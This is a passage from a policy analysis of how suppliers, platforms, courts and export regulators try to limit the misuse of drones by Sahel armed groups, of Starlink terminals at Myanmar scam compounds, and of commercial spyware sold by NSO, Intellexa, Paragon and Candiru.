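JNIM relies mostly on ready-made drones. Serwat names the DJI M30T, a professional model with a thermal camera that can carry two explosive charges and return for more. Muresan adds DJI's Mavic drones, which cost $500 to $700 each. A maker could in principle still restrict such drones, through a software update or a zone over northern Mali where they cannot fly. Local armies would lose little from such a zone, since Lyammouri and Milnes found that they rarely seem to fly small commercial drones from forward posts, but surveyors, farmers and aid agencies would lose more. The zone would also give JNIM a reason to keep its drones offline or pay someone to alter the software.

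The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, has moved further from consumer products. In February 2025 it used a modified FlyDragon FDG410, a Chinese surveillance drone that can lift up to ten kilograms. Since June 2025 it has also flown racing-style drones carrying anti-tank warheads from rocket-propelled grenades. In March 2026 Burkina Faso's army announced it had recovered four bare frames for drones of this kind, which suggests some armed group was assembling its own there. A racing-style drone usually runs freely available flight software and has no DJI account or no-fly map, so the maker has no way to disable it.

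There is little evidence that AI flies these drones. The closest to an exception is the FLA's attack on a camp at Gao in March 2026, which many reports called a drone swarm. The group sent about 25 drones in two waves, with 18 pilots. In a true swarm the aircraft coordinate among themselves, but the FLA had more than enough pilots to assign one to each drone in a wave. Lyammouri and Milnes use "swarm" to mean only a large coordinated launch.

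FLA footage also shows pilots shifting their "lock" to hit a target again as it moves for cover. A software tracker could be helping them, though Lyammouri and Milnes treat the manoeuvre as a sign of skill. Since July 2025 the group has also had drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't block the video and commands the cable carries, so these drones can withstand jamming without the AI target tracking that other armies use for that purpose. Mavic drones come with software that follows a chosen person or vehicle, but the published accounts do not establish that armed groups use it in attacks. The clearest reported use of AI is in publicity. ISS's *Drones* cites a specialist on armed groups who says that online AI tools help them turn drone footage into propaganda quickly.

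Controls on these groups' drones therefore have to work as controls on ordinary electronics. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a lack of drones, more than a lack of skill, probably prevents more damaging attacks. From Ukrainian training data, they estimate that the Gao attack took about 180 practice drones and 8,600 hours of training. At an assumed $500 each, the practice drones and the 25 used in the attack would cost about $100,000. If they are right, making drones scarcer or more expensive could reduce suicide attacks, which use up an aircraft each time. It would do less against JNIM, which mostly drops explosives and reuses the drone.

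### Bans and flight permits

In May 2022 the African Union's Peace and Security Council called for national laws on buying and using drones, to keep them from armed groups. Some countries already had such laws. Eagle Pubs' *Burkina Faso* lists a 2019 order on civilian drones, and Drone Laws describes the country's permit rules for aircraft of up to 150 kilograms. In January 2024 JNIM bombed an army detachment at Sollé, in the north of the country. Armed groups like JNIM do not apply for permits, so a permit system does not restrain them.

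In early 2023, the Central African Republic suspended all drone flights except its army's after an alleged rebel drone attack on a base of the Wagner Group, the Russian military company. UN experts thought the attack was probably a one-off, because government or allied forces had captured the drone. The rebels had therefore probably lost their drone before the ban began, and the ban grounded the drones that the UN peacekeeping mission used to watch over its own area. The government later lifted the suspension and required the mission to give notice of its flights. A lasting ban would also stop aid-funded delivery drones.

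Egypt's drone rules are among the strictest. A 2017 law requires permission from the Defence Ministry to import, own or fly one. Morais Figueiredo's data, which begin in January 2018, still include incidents there, but only a few. The low number might reflect the law, the strength of Egypt's army or the decline of the insurgency in Sinai.

Import controls fail largely at the border. ADF Magazine attributes armed groups' easy access to drones to porous borders and weak import checks, and *Weaponised Skies* (Kurt, 2025) reports that groups also capture drones in battle and buy them through illegal channels. In 2017 South African police arrested a suspected Islamic State operative with at least two commercial drones and a camera, reportedly bound for an armed group in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A wedding photographer might carry the same equipment, so it would not have looked unusual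 to a customs officer.

Two researchers writing in Daily Maverick (2025) urge Sahelian governments to regulate sales by drawing on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 governments coordinate export controls on arms and goods with military uses. South Africa is its only African member. China, where DJI and most makers of small drone parts have their factories, is not a member, though it has required licences for some drone exports since 2023. The 2025 attacks came after this requirement and mostly used models that anyone can buy in a shop.

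Permits still have one use in a war zone, which is to help identify drones. UN missions complain that they can't tell a hostile drone from a surveyor's, and a register of permitted flights would help them rule out lawful drones. To work, the register must be short, current and available to every force in the area. A ban that exempts only the army makes identification even easier, but it also grounds everyone who obeys it.

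### Starlink terminals in Myanmar's scam compounds

Unlike a drone, a satellite internet terminal works only while the company provides service. SpaceX's Starlink connects a rooftop antenna to satellites. SpaceX has to know roughly where the antenna is to serve it, and it can disable a single unit by its identification number, according to the Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*. It doesn't need the user's name to do this, which matters because the trade is full of resellers.

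Criminal groups run walled compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand, where workers, some of them trafficked, defraud people abroad through false romances and investments. The compounds got their internet connection from Thailand until February 2025, when Thailand cut cross-border access to the five zones that housed them. Some compounds already had Starlink satellite internet, and many more then installed it. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites phone data from the charity International Justice Mission, which found 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year before. Before February, Starlink had too little traffic to register among Myanmar's internet providers. From 3 July to 1 October it ranked first every day, according to the AFP report in Tuoi Tre News' *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers*.

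Pressure on SpaceX came mostly from outside Myanmar. US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company in July, and in October a congressional committee opened an inquiry. The same month AFP published an investigation into the antennas on the roofs of scam compounds, according to eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. Myanmar's army then raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and displayed 30 sets of Starlink equipment. Within days a SpaceX executive announced that the company had "proactively identified and disabled" more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The Record could not establish when SpaceX had switched them off (*SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*), so the company may have acted before the press coverage without announcing it.

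No one outside SpaceX knows what share of the compounds' terminals this was. The April figure counts connections, not antennas, covers only eight compounds, and predates the summer's growth. The Stimson Center cites reports that SpaceX missed some units at KK Park and at another compound, Deko Park. In November the US Justice Department obtained seizure warrants for terminals at several sites and indicated that SpaceX should disable them, so some were probably still working a month after the announcement.

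The operators' next moves are harder to trace because the cut-off coincided with the army's raid. More than 1,500 people fled KK Park for Thailand in the following days, and the army later blew up many of its buildings. The Stimson Center expects operators to smuggle in new terminals, move elsewhere or change to another satellite company. They had already switched from Thai cables to Starlink within months.

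Scam operators could replace 2,500 terminals for $1.25 million, assuming a black-market price of $500 each. The US Treasury estimated that Americans alone lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scams run from Southeast Asia. A single sweep therefore interrupts work for some days but costs the industry little. Monthly sweeps by SpaceX would raise the cost of replacements to $15 million a year, which the industry could still afford, but the interruptions would hurt more, because a worker who has spent weeks courting a victim may lose them by going silent. The Stimson Center recommends regular checks, using compound locations that charities and police already collect, and common rules among satellite companies so that scam operators can't simply change supplier.

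SpaceX disabled Starlink terminals in Myanmar by location, although it could have justified disabling every terminal in the country because Starlink has no licence there. This spared most of the doctors, journalists and aid workers who depend on the service in a country where 80 of 330 cities have no conventional internet access. DJI's offer to ground every drone in Ukraine would not have spared legitimate users in this way. Disabling terminals by location works against scam compounds because they stay in one place and employ thousands of people. If a militia carried one terminal on a pickup truck and switched it on for an hour in a different village each night, that terminal would be much harder to distinguish from one at a nearby clinic.

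## Supplier contracts and platform lawsuits against spyware

SpaceX can disable a terminal because every terminal depends on its satellites. Phone spyware sellers, by contrast, usually install the system on the customer's premises and say that only the customer runs it. Nearly all of these customers are government agencies, which courts in weak states rarely restrain. The seller can try to restrain them through its contract. Companies whose apps and advertising networks the spyware exploits can also act, usually against the seller, which is a private company they can locate.

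### The usual clauses

Spyware contracts are confidential, though sellers describe some of their terms in published policies and a few contracts have been disclosed in court. A typical contract names the end user, usually one police force or intelligence agency, and bars it from passing the spyware to anyone else. It limits targets to people suspected of terrorism or serious crime and lets the seller suspend or end the service if the customer breaks these terms. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, says its customers must also hand over the system's logs when the company investigates a complaint.

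Naming the end user in a contract achieves less when an intermediary handles the sale. WhatsApp's 2019 lawsuit against NSO included a contract between NSO and a local reseller for a Pegasus system for Ghana's telecoms regulator, an unlikely body to investigate terrorism.

The limit on targets is weak because the customer's own law usually decides who counts as a terrorist. A government that charges reporters under its terrorism act can spy on them without breaching the contract. Google's *Buying Spying* notes that sellers defend their tools by pointing to police and counterterrorism work, while researchers keep finding them used against reporters, dissidents and opposition politicians. NSO has built one limit into the product. It says Pegasus can't infect phones with American numbers, and the Guardian reported in 2021 that the company had blocked British ones too. These blocks protect people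 whose governments can hurt NSO, but not, for example, a journalist with a Salvadoran number.

The seller's right to end the service could be powerful. Phone makers keep repairing the flaws that spyware relies on, so a customer that stops receiving ways to exploit new flaws soon has a system that infects few phones. But the seller has to learn of the misuse and be willing to lose the customer.

### What Intellexa's staff could see

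The best evidence of what a spyware seller can learn about its customers comes from the leaked files of Intellexa, a group of companies that sells Predator. Inside Story, Haaretz and WAV Research Collective published an investigation of the files in December 2025, with Amnesty International as technical partner. Amnesty's *To Catch a Predator* describes a training video from mid-2023 in which an instructor connects to a customer's system using TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-support program. When a colleague asks whether this is a test system, the instructor says it is a live customer's. The TeamViewer panel listed at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Eagle and Phoenix.

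A staff member browsed the customer's logs for about half an hour. The logs recorded a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the link sent, the phone's internet address and its software versions. Nothing in the video suggests that the customer had approved the connection. The remote computer also had a login page open, with a username filled in, for the dashboard that customers use to choose targets and read what the spyware collects.

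Amnesty International concludes that Intellexa staff had access to the most sensitive parts of the system. The video shows the login page but not the data behind it, so it doesn't prove that anyone at Intellexa read a victim's messages. Amnesty also cautions that the company may not have had this access to every customer's system, or at all times. The access was probably not an isolated case, since Intellexa bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021 and Amnesty identified seven likely customers when it mapped Predator servers that September.

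Other sellers say they have no such view. NSO told the European Union's data protection supervisor in 2023 that it "is not privy to the data collected". The Intellexa files contain no evidence about NSO's systems, so they can't refute this. But they weaken the general claim that a seller cannot know how customers use its spyware. Any system this complicated needs repairs, so a seller with no link to its customers' systems has agreed to work without one. A link good enough for repairs can also be good enough for the seller to notice that a police force is targeting lawyers.

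Customers want secrecy, and sellers have a legal reason to grant it. Amnesty International points out that a company that helps operate its spyware may become liable for misuse. The evidence a seller needs to enforce its contract could therefore also be used against it in court. The lawyer for Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder, responded to the leak by saying Dilian had not "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else". Legislators could reverse the incentive for secrecy by holding sellers responsible for what a reasonable check would have found, whether or not they checked.

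Intellexa seems to have used its access for technical support. In the summer of 2025, someone sent a Predator link to a human rights lawyer in Balochistan, a province of Pakistan where the authorities often shut down the internet. The United States had already imposed sanctions on Intellexa by then (see the next section).

### How often sellers end contracts

NSO publishes the fullest figures on terminations, but outsiders can't check them because it doesn't name its customers. In its 2021 transparency report, NSO said it had 60 customers in 45 countries and had disconnected five since 2016 for misuse, giving up more than $100 million in revenue. It reported suspending or terminating six more in 2022 and 2023, at a cost of $57 million. For 2024 it reported three investigations and one termination.

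That makes at most 12 customers in nine years, or about 1.3 a year. With 60 customers, the average chance of losing the service would be about 2 percent a year. The chance is higher for a customer that abuses the system, but how much higher depends on how many do. If ten of the 60 were abusing it, their chance would be about 13 percent a year.

According to the same reports, NSO gave up roughly $20 million for each customer it disconnected before mid-2021 and nearly $10 million for each one it disconnected in 2022 and 2023, which may explain why it disconnected so few.

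At least one contract termination has outside support. In 2021 the English High Court found that agents of Dubai's ruler had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers. NSO told the court it had ended a customer's contract. In 2020 it had warned one of the lawyers, through an adviser, that somebody might have misused its software against her. So NSO could identify a target once it had reason to look, even though it was not "privy" to the data.

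### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, another Israeli company, presented itself as a responsible seller that dealt only with democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp told more than 90 people that it believed they had been targeted with Graphite, Paragon's spyware. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had mapped Paragon's servers and given the results to WhatsApp's owner, Meta, according to its report *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). Meta said the details had been pivotal to its own investigation. Several of the people warned were Italians, among them the editor of the news site Fanpage and activists who rescue migrants at sea.

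Sources disagree about what happened to the Italian contracts. In February 2025 the Guardian and Haaretz reported that Paragon had cut Italy off for breaking its terms. Days later an Italian minister told parliament that no contract had ended, and the intelligence services then said they and Paragon had agreed to suspend use during the inquiries. In June parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that the services had first suspended and then ended the contracts after the public outcry. The committee found that the services had lawfully spied on two of the activists, and found no evidence that they had targeted the editor.

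Paragon replied that it had offered the government and parliament a way to establish whether anyone had used its system against the editor, and that it terminated the contracts when they declined. The Italian side confirmed that it had refused the offer because accepting would have given a foreign company access to confidential records, but said both sides had agreed to end the relationship. Days later Citizen Lab reported forensic traces of Graphite on the phone of another Fanpage journalist. Nobody has publicly established who put the spyware there.

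Both versions can be partly true, since each side had reason to claim the decision. The accounts agree that Paragon asked to check and Italy refused. A contract can make such a refusal a ground for termination, so the seller can act even though it can't see the system. But Paragon began asking only after WhatsApp had found the victims, and Italy has a free press and a committee with the power to question its spies. A customer in a country with neither would probably face fewer questions.

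### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

The suspected customers were often the victims' own governments, so the company whose product the spyware exploits is a more promising enforcer than the victims' police. WhatsApp's case against NSO has gone further than any other such lawsuit.

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp repaired the flaw, warned the targets and sued NSO in California that October. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and so shared their immunity from lawsuits. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected the argument in November 2021 (Stempel 2021, *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware*). Microsoft, Google and Cisco had supported WhatsApp. Under the ruling, other private companies that work for governments can't claim their clients' immunity either,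 at least in that court.

The lawsuit alone did not stop NSO. Documents unsealed in 2024 showed that the company had kept developing ways to infect phones through WhatsApp after the suit began. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for breaking federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. She also found that NSO had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019 (Rijo 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*).

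In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. That October, Judge Hamilton ruled the punitive damages excessive and cut them to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

The cut to about $4.4 million removed most of the award's deterrent effect. According to the unsealed documents, a one-year Pegasus licence cost up to $6.8 million. At that price, the jury's award equalled about 25 licences, and the reduced award is less than the price of one. The judgment also came more than six years after the offence. At the 15 percent annual return assumed earlier, $4.4 million paid six years later costs about $1.9 million at the time of the offence, which may well be less than NSO's legal bills.

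Hamilton's injunction, issued the same month, was the more serious penalty. It bars NSO from building, selling or using technology that interacts with WhatsApp, directly or through a proxy, and from opening WhatsApp accounts without permission. NSO must also destroy the code it used and the data it took. The company appealed in November 2025 and called the outcome "catastrophic" (Smalley, 2025, *NSO Group appeals court order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*). It failed to get a stay suspending the injunction during the appeal.

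The appeal covers liability, the injunction and damages, and the Ninth Circuit has apparently not ruled on it. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, submitted a brief in May 2026, and its *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) listed the parties as still filing written arguments after that. Eleven civil society groups, including Privacy International and the Committee to Protect Journalists, also backed WhatsApp that month in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). If the court overturns the finding of liability, it will probably overturn the injunction too.

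### Why a California court could hear the case

People whose phones NSO's customers infected have had much less success in the same courts. Between June 2020 and November 2021, someone used Pegasus at least 226 times against Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet. They sued NSO in California in 2022, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2024 as "entirely foreign". The Ninth Circuit revived it in April 2025, holding that he had been too hasty, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit revives El Salvador journalists’ suit against Israeli spyware firm* (2025). A different judge dismissed it again on 30 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, according to Smalley's *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (2026). The journalists' lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’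 Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

WhatsApp and the Salvadoran journalists both argued that the attacks had passed through computers in California. WhatsApp owned the computers in its case. It also had a contract with NSO, which needed WhatsApp accounts to reach its targets, because anyone who opens an account accepts terms that forbid hacking the service. The journalists have no agreement with NSO to enforce. A court in El Salvador would have to act against a foreign company with no local office, and perhaps expose its own government as the customer.

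The court's jurisdiction over NSO rested only partly on the terms of service, and the servers probably mattered more. *When Courts Reach the Merits Spyware Loses*, by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that NSO can no longer complain that an American trial is inconvenient, since WhatsApp questioned NSO's witnesses and they testified in California. The El Faro case failed despite this argument.

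Platforms can enforce their terms of service against more than spyware, and those terms apply even in countries where local courts barely function. A fraudster in Port-au-Prince who opens an account accepts much the same rules as one in Ohio. But a judgment hurts only a defendant with assets or business interests the court can reach. NSO defended itself in court partly because it wanted American customers and investors.

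A platform's lawsuit also gives the victims no remedy of their own. WhatsApp receives all of the compensation, which covered its costs in responding to the attack but not any harm to the 1,400 targets. The El Faro journalists had asked the court to make NSO delete their data and name the customer.

### What the injunction leaves open

WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026 and accused NSO of breaking the injunction. Its evidence was a declaration by one Meta investigator, who attributed 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO. Meta withheld the details of how it had linked them to NSO. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp had not met the standard of "clear and convincing evidence". She said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Rijo stresses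 that she did not find that NSO had complied.

WhatsApp's caution was reasonable, since a seller that learns how a platform recognises its accounts can disguise the next ones. Apple dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring platforms to disclose such methods would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That overstates the risk, because WhatsApp won the main case on evidence it was willing to show. A court also can't punish a company on one investigator's word. A neutral expert appointed by the judge and bound to secrecy might be able to test the evidence without giving it to NSO.

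The injunction binds NSO and those acting with it, so it does not restrain Paragon, whose spyware WhatsApp detected in use in the months before the damages trial. It also protects only WhatsApp. Under this order, NSO remains free to attack phones through web browsers or other messaging apps, and Citizen Lab's *Recent reports* describes a Pegasus infection from 2026. The injunction removes one route into a phone, and its deterrent value depends on how good NSO's other routes are. NSO's word "catastrophic" suggests that WhatsApp was an important route, though a company asking a court to lift an order has every reason to exaggerate.

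WhatsApp got faster results by warning spyware targets than by suing. Its warnings to Paragon's targets in January 2025 led within weeks to a political scandal in Italy and the suspension of the country's use of Paragon's spyware, while its lawsuit against NSO Group took six years to produce an injunction. Warnings also let victims know they were targeted, so they can change phones or find a lawyer. They work best where newspapers are free to report on them.

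### Spyware in online advertising

Sellers that lose access to one service can look for another, and some have turned to online advertising. When a web page loads, advertisers bid in an automated auction to show an ad to that visitor. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) found with high confidence that an Israeli advertising company, Discover-Tech, had used such ads to deliver spyware to devices at the news network Al Jazeera. The spyware came from Candiru, which the US government had blacklisted in 2021. The ads targeted at least 45 devices in 2024 and 2025, and they worked without a click. Amnesty had already found in the leaked files that Intellexa was marketing a similar method, but Citizen Lab was the first to demonstrate real infections by this route.

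The case against Candiru rests on firm technical evidence, including Al Jazeera's network logs and a file recovered from one of its devices. The claim that Discover-Tech existed mainly to serve spyware companies is an inference. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, notes that Citizen Lab says only that this "appears" to have been the firm's main purpose. Satter (2026), in *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say*, reports that Confiant, an advertising security company that investigated in parallel, tied only a tiny fraction of Discover-Tech's ads to Candiru. Citizen Lab and Confiant both say Discover-Tech also used its ads to identify and track people, which could explain many of the others.

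Discover-Tech was registered in March 2020. Less than four months later it was on the vendor list of IAB Europe, an industry association, and Google also listed it that year. Both lists rely heavily on what companies declare about themselves. *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* (Kaňuchová, 2026) reports that one of Discover-Tech's directors from 2020 to 2025 had co-founded two surveillance firms, so a check of its directors would have raised questions. Candiru would have found it much harder to get listed under its own name after the United States blacklisted it, but with Discover-Tech as an intermediary it didn't need its own listing.

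The sums were too small to give the ad networks much reason to look closely. *Targeted ads delivered spyware to 45 devices through a vendor Google listed* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Discover-Tech spent about $109,000 on 442 million ads between March and June 2026, or roughly 25 cents per thousand. The ads ran on about 120,000 websites and in 75,000 apps. One advertising platform, Eskimi, said only "a few hundred dollars" had passed through it. Automated checks found nothing because the ads sent malicious code only to chosen targets.

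After the researchers alerted them, Google cut off Discover-Tech in early October 2026 and the advertising company Vungle paused its access pending a review. Citizen Lab says IAB Europe delisted Discover-Tech on 8 October, but Rijo could not confirm this. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body that certifies advertising companies, still listed it when Rijo published on 19 October. Citizen Lab had asked 13 companies and organisations for comment, and eight, including IAB Europe and Microsoft's advertising exchange, had not replied by its deadline.

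Google had already faced this problem in 2025, when it and its partners identified companies that Intellexa had created to enter the advertising business. The partners closed those companies' accounts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that several hundred accounts have been allegedly targeted*. Discover-Tech kept its listing for most of another year. When accounts are closed one company at a time, a new front company only has to register and wait a few months. Advertising networks could make that harder by checking owners and directors before listing a bidder, and by sharing the names behind the companies they remove. Such checks would also slow down honest small advertisers, but networks could reserve the strictest ones for firms that want to run their own code inside an ad.

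## Export licences, sanctions and prosecutions in the spyware trade

Platforms such as WhatsApp usually act against a spyware company after its customers have attacked someone's phone. The government of the country where the company operates can step in earlier by refusing an export licence. It can also freeze the company's money or prosecute its executives. These powers matter most where the buyer's own courts are weak, because officials outside the buyer's country hold them, in places like Athens, Sofia and Washington.

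Export rules formally cover almost the whole trade. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2025) counted 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, 25 of them in Israel, Italy and India. According to their country lists, 41 of the 43 are in countries that apply the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, and the other two are in China. The count relies on public sources, which describe European firms better than Chinese or Russian ones.

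### The steps of a licence

An exporter needs a licence only if its product fits a technical description on the control list. Since 2013 the Wassenaar list has covered systems that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to extract or change its data. EU countries reported only two licence applications for phone-unlocking and other forensic tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 EU companies make them. Bromley and Maletta suggest that many of these tools fall outside the list's description.

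The list does not include face recognition. In 2024 the United States proposed requiring export licences for systems that scan crowds, but most governments have resisted controls on openly used surveillance tools because they fear disrupting legitimate trade. A camera company selling to a private security firm abroad therefore rarely needs an export licence.

Since 2021, the EU has had a "catch-all" rule for surveillance products that are not on its export control list. A company needs a licence if the authorities say so, or if it becomes aware that the buyer may use the product for repression. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, found no report that any authority or company had invoked the rule. Companies have little reason to, because reporting a suspicion puts their own sale at risk. Governments also disagree about whether it counts as an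 export when a foreign customer uses spyware on the seller's server without downloading it.

If a product needs a licence, the company describes the product and names the purchaser, the end user and the intended use. The end user usually signs a statement promising not to pass the product on and to respect limits on its use. The EU has agreed standard wording for such promises on small arms, but none exists for spyware. One government told Bromley and Brockmann that it was drafting a new template and might include wording on spyware.

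Officials then assess the risk. EU rules tell them to refuse a licence when there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the product to commit or facilitate internal repression or serious violations of human rights. For private deployers, the most serious gap in the EU rules is that this test applies to sales to "armed forces or internal security forces or similar entities". Bromley and Brockmann point out that a sale to a private company may fall outside it, even if that company runs spyware on a government's behalf.

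The assessment also requires people who understand the software and know the buyer. Smaller countries may have neither a technical expert in the licensing office nor an embassy in the buyer's country. An exporter can often challenge a refusal in court. The government may then have to show how the product could lead to abuse, which is harder for spyware than for rifles.

An export licence can limit who uses the product, where and how. Checking compliance after delivery is probably the weakest step, because spyware runs in secret on the customer's computers, whereas an inspector can count rifles in an armoury. Bromley and Brockmann suggest watching the press, asking embassies for reports of misuse and requiring the seller to report it. All three depend on somebody outside the government noticing the misuse. Licensing officials could get better information if the licence required the seller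 to have access to the customer's logs and to report what it finds there.

### What European governments approve

EU governments refused 81 export licences for surveillance products in 2019 and granted 44, according to EU figures that Bromley and Maletta collected. In 2021 they refused 35 and granted 115. From 2019 to 2021 they granted 8 to 11 licences a year for intrusion software, though some of these may have covered tools for testing a client's security. The figures leave out companies that never applied and don't show who the approved buyers were.

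For *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU member states for the export data they send to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Seven supplied it. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, all among the largest exporters, refused or did not reply. When two governments asked the Commission how to answer such requests, it sent them wording for a refusal, which they copied almost word for word.

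The replies show that Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, phone interception equipment or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers had documented the government's use of such tools against journalists and activists. Poland licensed exports of interception equipment to Rwanda in 2023. Rwanda's government had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, according to Human Rights Watch. Poland's ministry said several agencies had examined the sale and found no risk of abuse. Bulgaria's ministry said it tolerated no abuses and declined to discuss the sales, citing commercial secrecy.

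Both cases show that a sale can go ahead despite a poor human rights record. The law requires governments to take that record into account, but an official can do so and still approve the sale. Neither case proves that the exported equipment harmed anyone, because the data do not identify the product, the seller or the agency that received it.

The Commission has also made the decisions hard to check. Its 2024 guidelines ask governments to list product types and destinations separately, so readers can learn that a country exported spyware and that it exported something to Rwanda, but not usually whether it exported spyware to Rwanda. The Commission says combined figures could identify the few companies in the trade. That is a real concern for a country with one exporter, but a weak reason to hide where such a dangerous product goes. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the law by September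 2026, and Human Rights Watch wants the law to require governments to publish the exporter, the end user and the decision for each application.

### A flight to Khartoum

On 18 May 2022 an eight-seat Cessna flew from Cyprus to Khartoum, Sudan's capital, where two jeeps from the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) met it. It flew back after 45 minutes. The RSF is a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed militias accused of crimes against humanity in Darfur. It formally belonged to the Sudanese state, but its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, ran it as a private army.

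The fullest account is the European Press Prize's text of *Flight of the Predator*, a 2022 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, Haaretz and Inside Story. The reporters identified a plane from a selfie posted online by an engineer at Intellexa, the seller of the Predator spyware. They then used flight records and passenger lists to link the plane to Tal Dilian.

The evidence for the flight is strong, but the evidence for its cargo rests on three independent, unnamed sources, who said it was EU-made surveillance technology that could turn phones into listening devices. An RSF commander, also unnamed, said the group had moved the equipment to Darfur so that the army could not seize it. Amnesty International's *Global* lends further support, reporting in 2023 that technical traces linked to Predator pointed to its presence in Sudan, though the traces do not show who was using it.

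If the cargo was Predator, the exporter needed an individual licence, because intrusion software has been on the EU's control list since 2014. EU law required the exporter to apply in the country where it was based, most likely Greece or Cyprus. The EU had banned arms sales to Sudan since 1994, but its specific bans on surveillance equipment covered only Iran, Syria, Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia. Stopping the sale therefore depended on the ordinary licence assessment. Given the RSF's record in Darfur, it is hard to see how an honest assessment could have led to approval.

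The Greek and Cypriot authorities refused to tell the reporters whether Intellexa had applied for a licence. Either Intellexa delivered the spyware without a licence, which would be smuggling, or an official approved its export to a militia. The digital rights group Homo Digitalis had asked the Greek authorities for their licensing statistics and got no answer. In December 2022 the Greek government admitted licensing a sale of Predator to Madagascar, so at least some of Intellexa's exports had official approval.

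A European Parliament committee on spyware had sent members to Greece and Cyprus that November, but such committees can't compel witnesses or bring charges. In Greece, official inquiries focused on the hacking of Greek phones. One agency concluded, without examining Intellexa's bank accounts, that the state had no contract with the company.

In April 2023 the RSF and Sudan's army went to war. Within days, Greece's main opposition party accused the Greek government over exports of Predator spyware to Sudan, according to Inkstick's *Sudan’s Cyber War*. Nobody has shown how much the spyware helped the RSF in the fighting.

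### Sales through intermediaries

The Khartoum flight apparently went straight to the user, but many sales pass through intermediaries. This weakens the licence because officials examine the buyer named on the application. Suppose an Italian company applies to sell spyware to a reseller in Singapore, and Italian officials check the reseller and approve the sale. If the reseller then sells to an agency in a third country, only Singapore's officials can stop it. The reseller may have promised the Italian authorities not to re-export, but the authorities can't enforce that promise unless they discover the resale.

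Companies can move most surveillance products, including spyware, between EU member states without an export licence. A group with offices in several member states can therefore try to export from whichever one reviews applications least strictly.

*Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes several sales of surveillance technology through resellers and brokers. Bangladesh bans trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance equipment through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought equipment from Passitora, a company in the Intellexa group, through Toru Group, a Swiss-run broker based in the British Virgin Islands. In Mexico, resellers of NSO Group's Pegasus wrote vague contracts that hid both the product and its maker.

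Industry insiders told Roberts and colleagues that each broker adds 10 to 15 percent to the price of an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An exploit that starts at $1 million would cost between $1.33 million and $1.52 million after three brokers. The researchers infer that such mark-ups put the best tools beyond the reach of smaller states, which may be true, but a militia leader with gold mines can afford them.

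These estimates come from two online roundtables and some individual interviews in autumn 2025. The participants are unnamed, some are brokers, and readers can't check their figures. The evidence on Bangladesh and Mexico is firmer because it comes from published investigations and documents.

Roberts and colleagues recommend that brokers bidding for government contracts disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies. They also propose more complete company registers and a voluntary certificate that would speed up licensing for low-risk sales. The certificate would appeal mainly to brokers that already want to deal with Western governments. More complete registers would help more, because they would also cover companies that would never apply for one. Officials could then see, for example, that Passitora belonged to Intellexa.

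### Hackers for hire

A private client who wants somebody's emails need not buy spyware at all. He can pay a firm to steal them.

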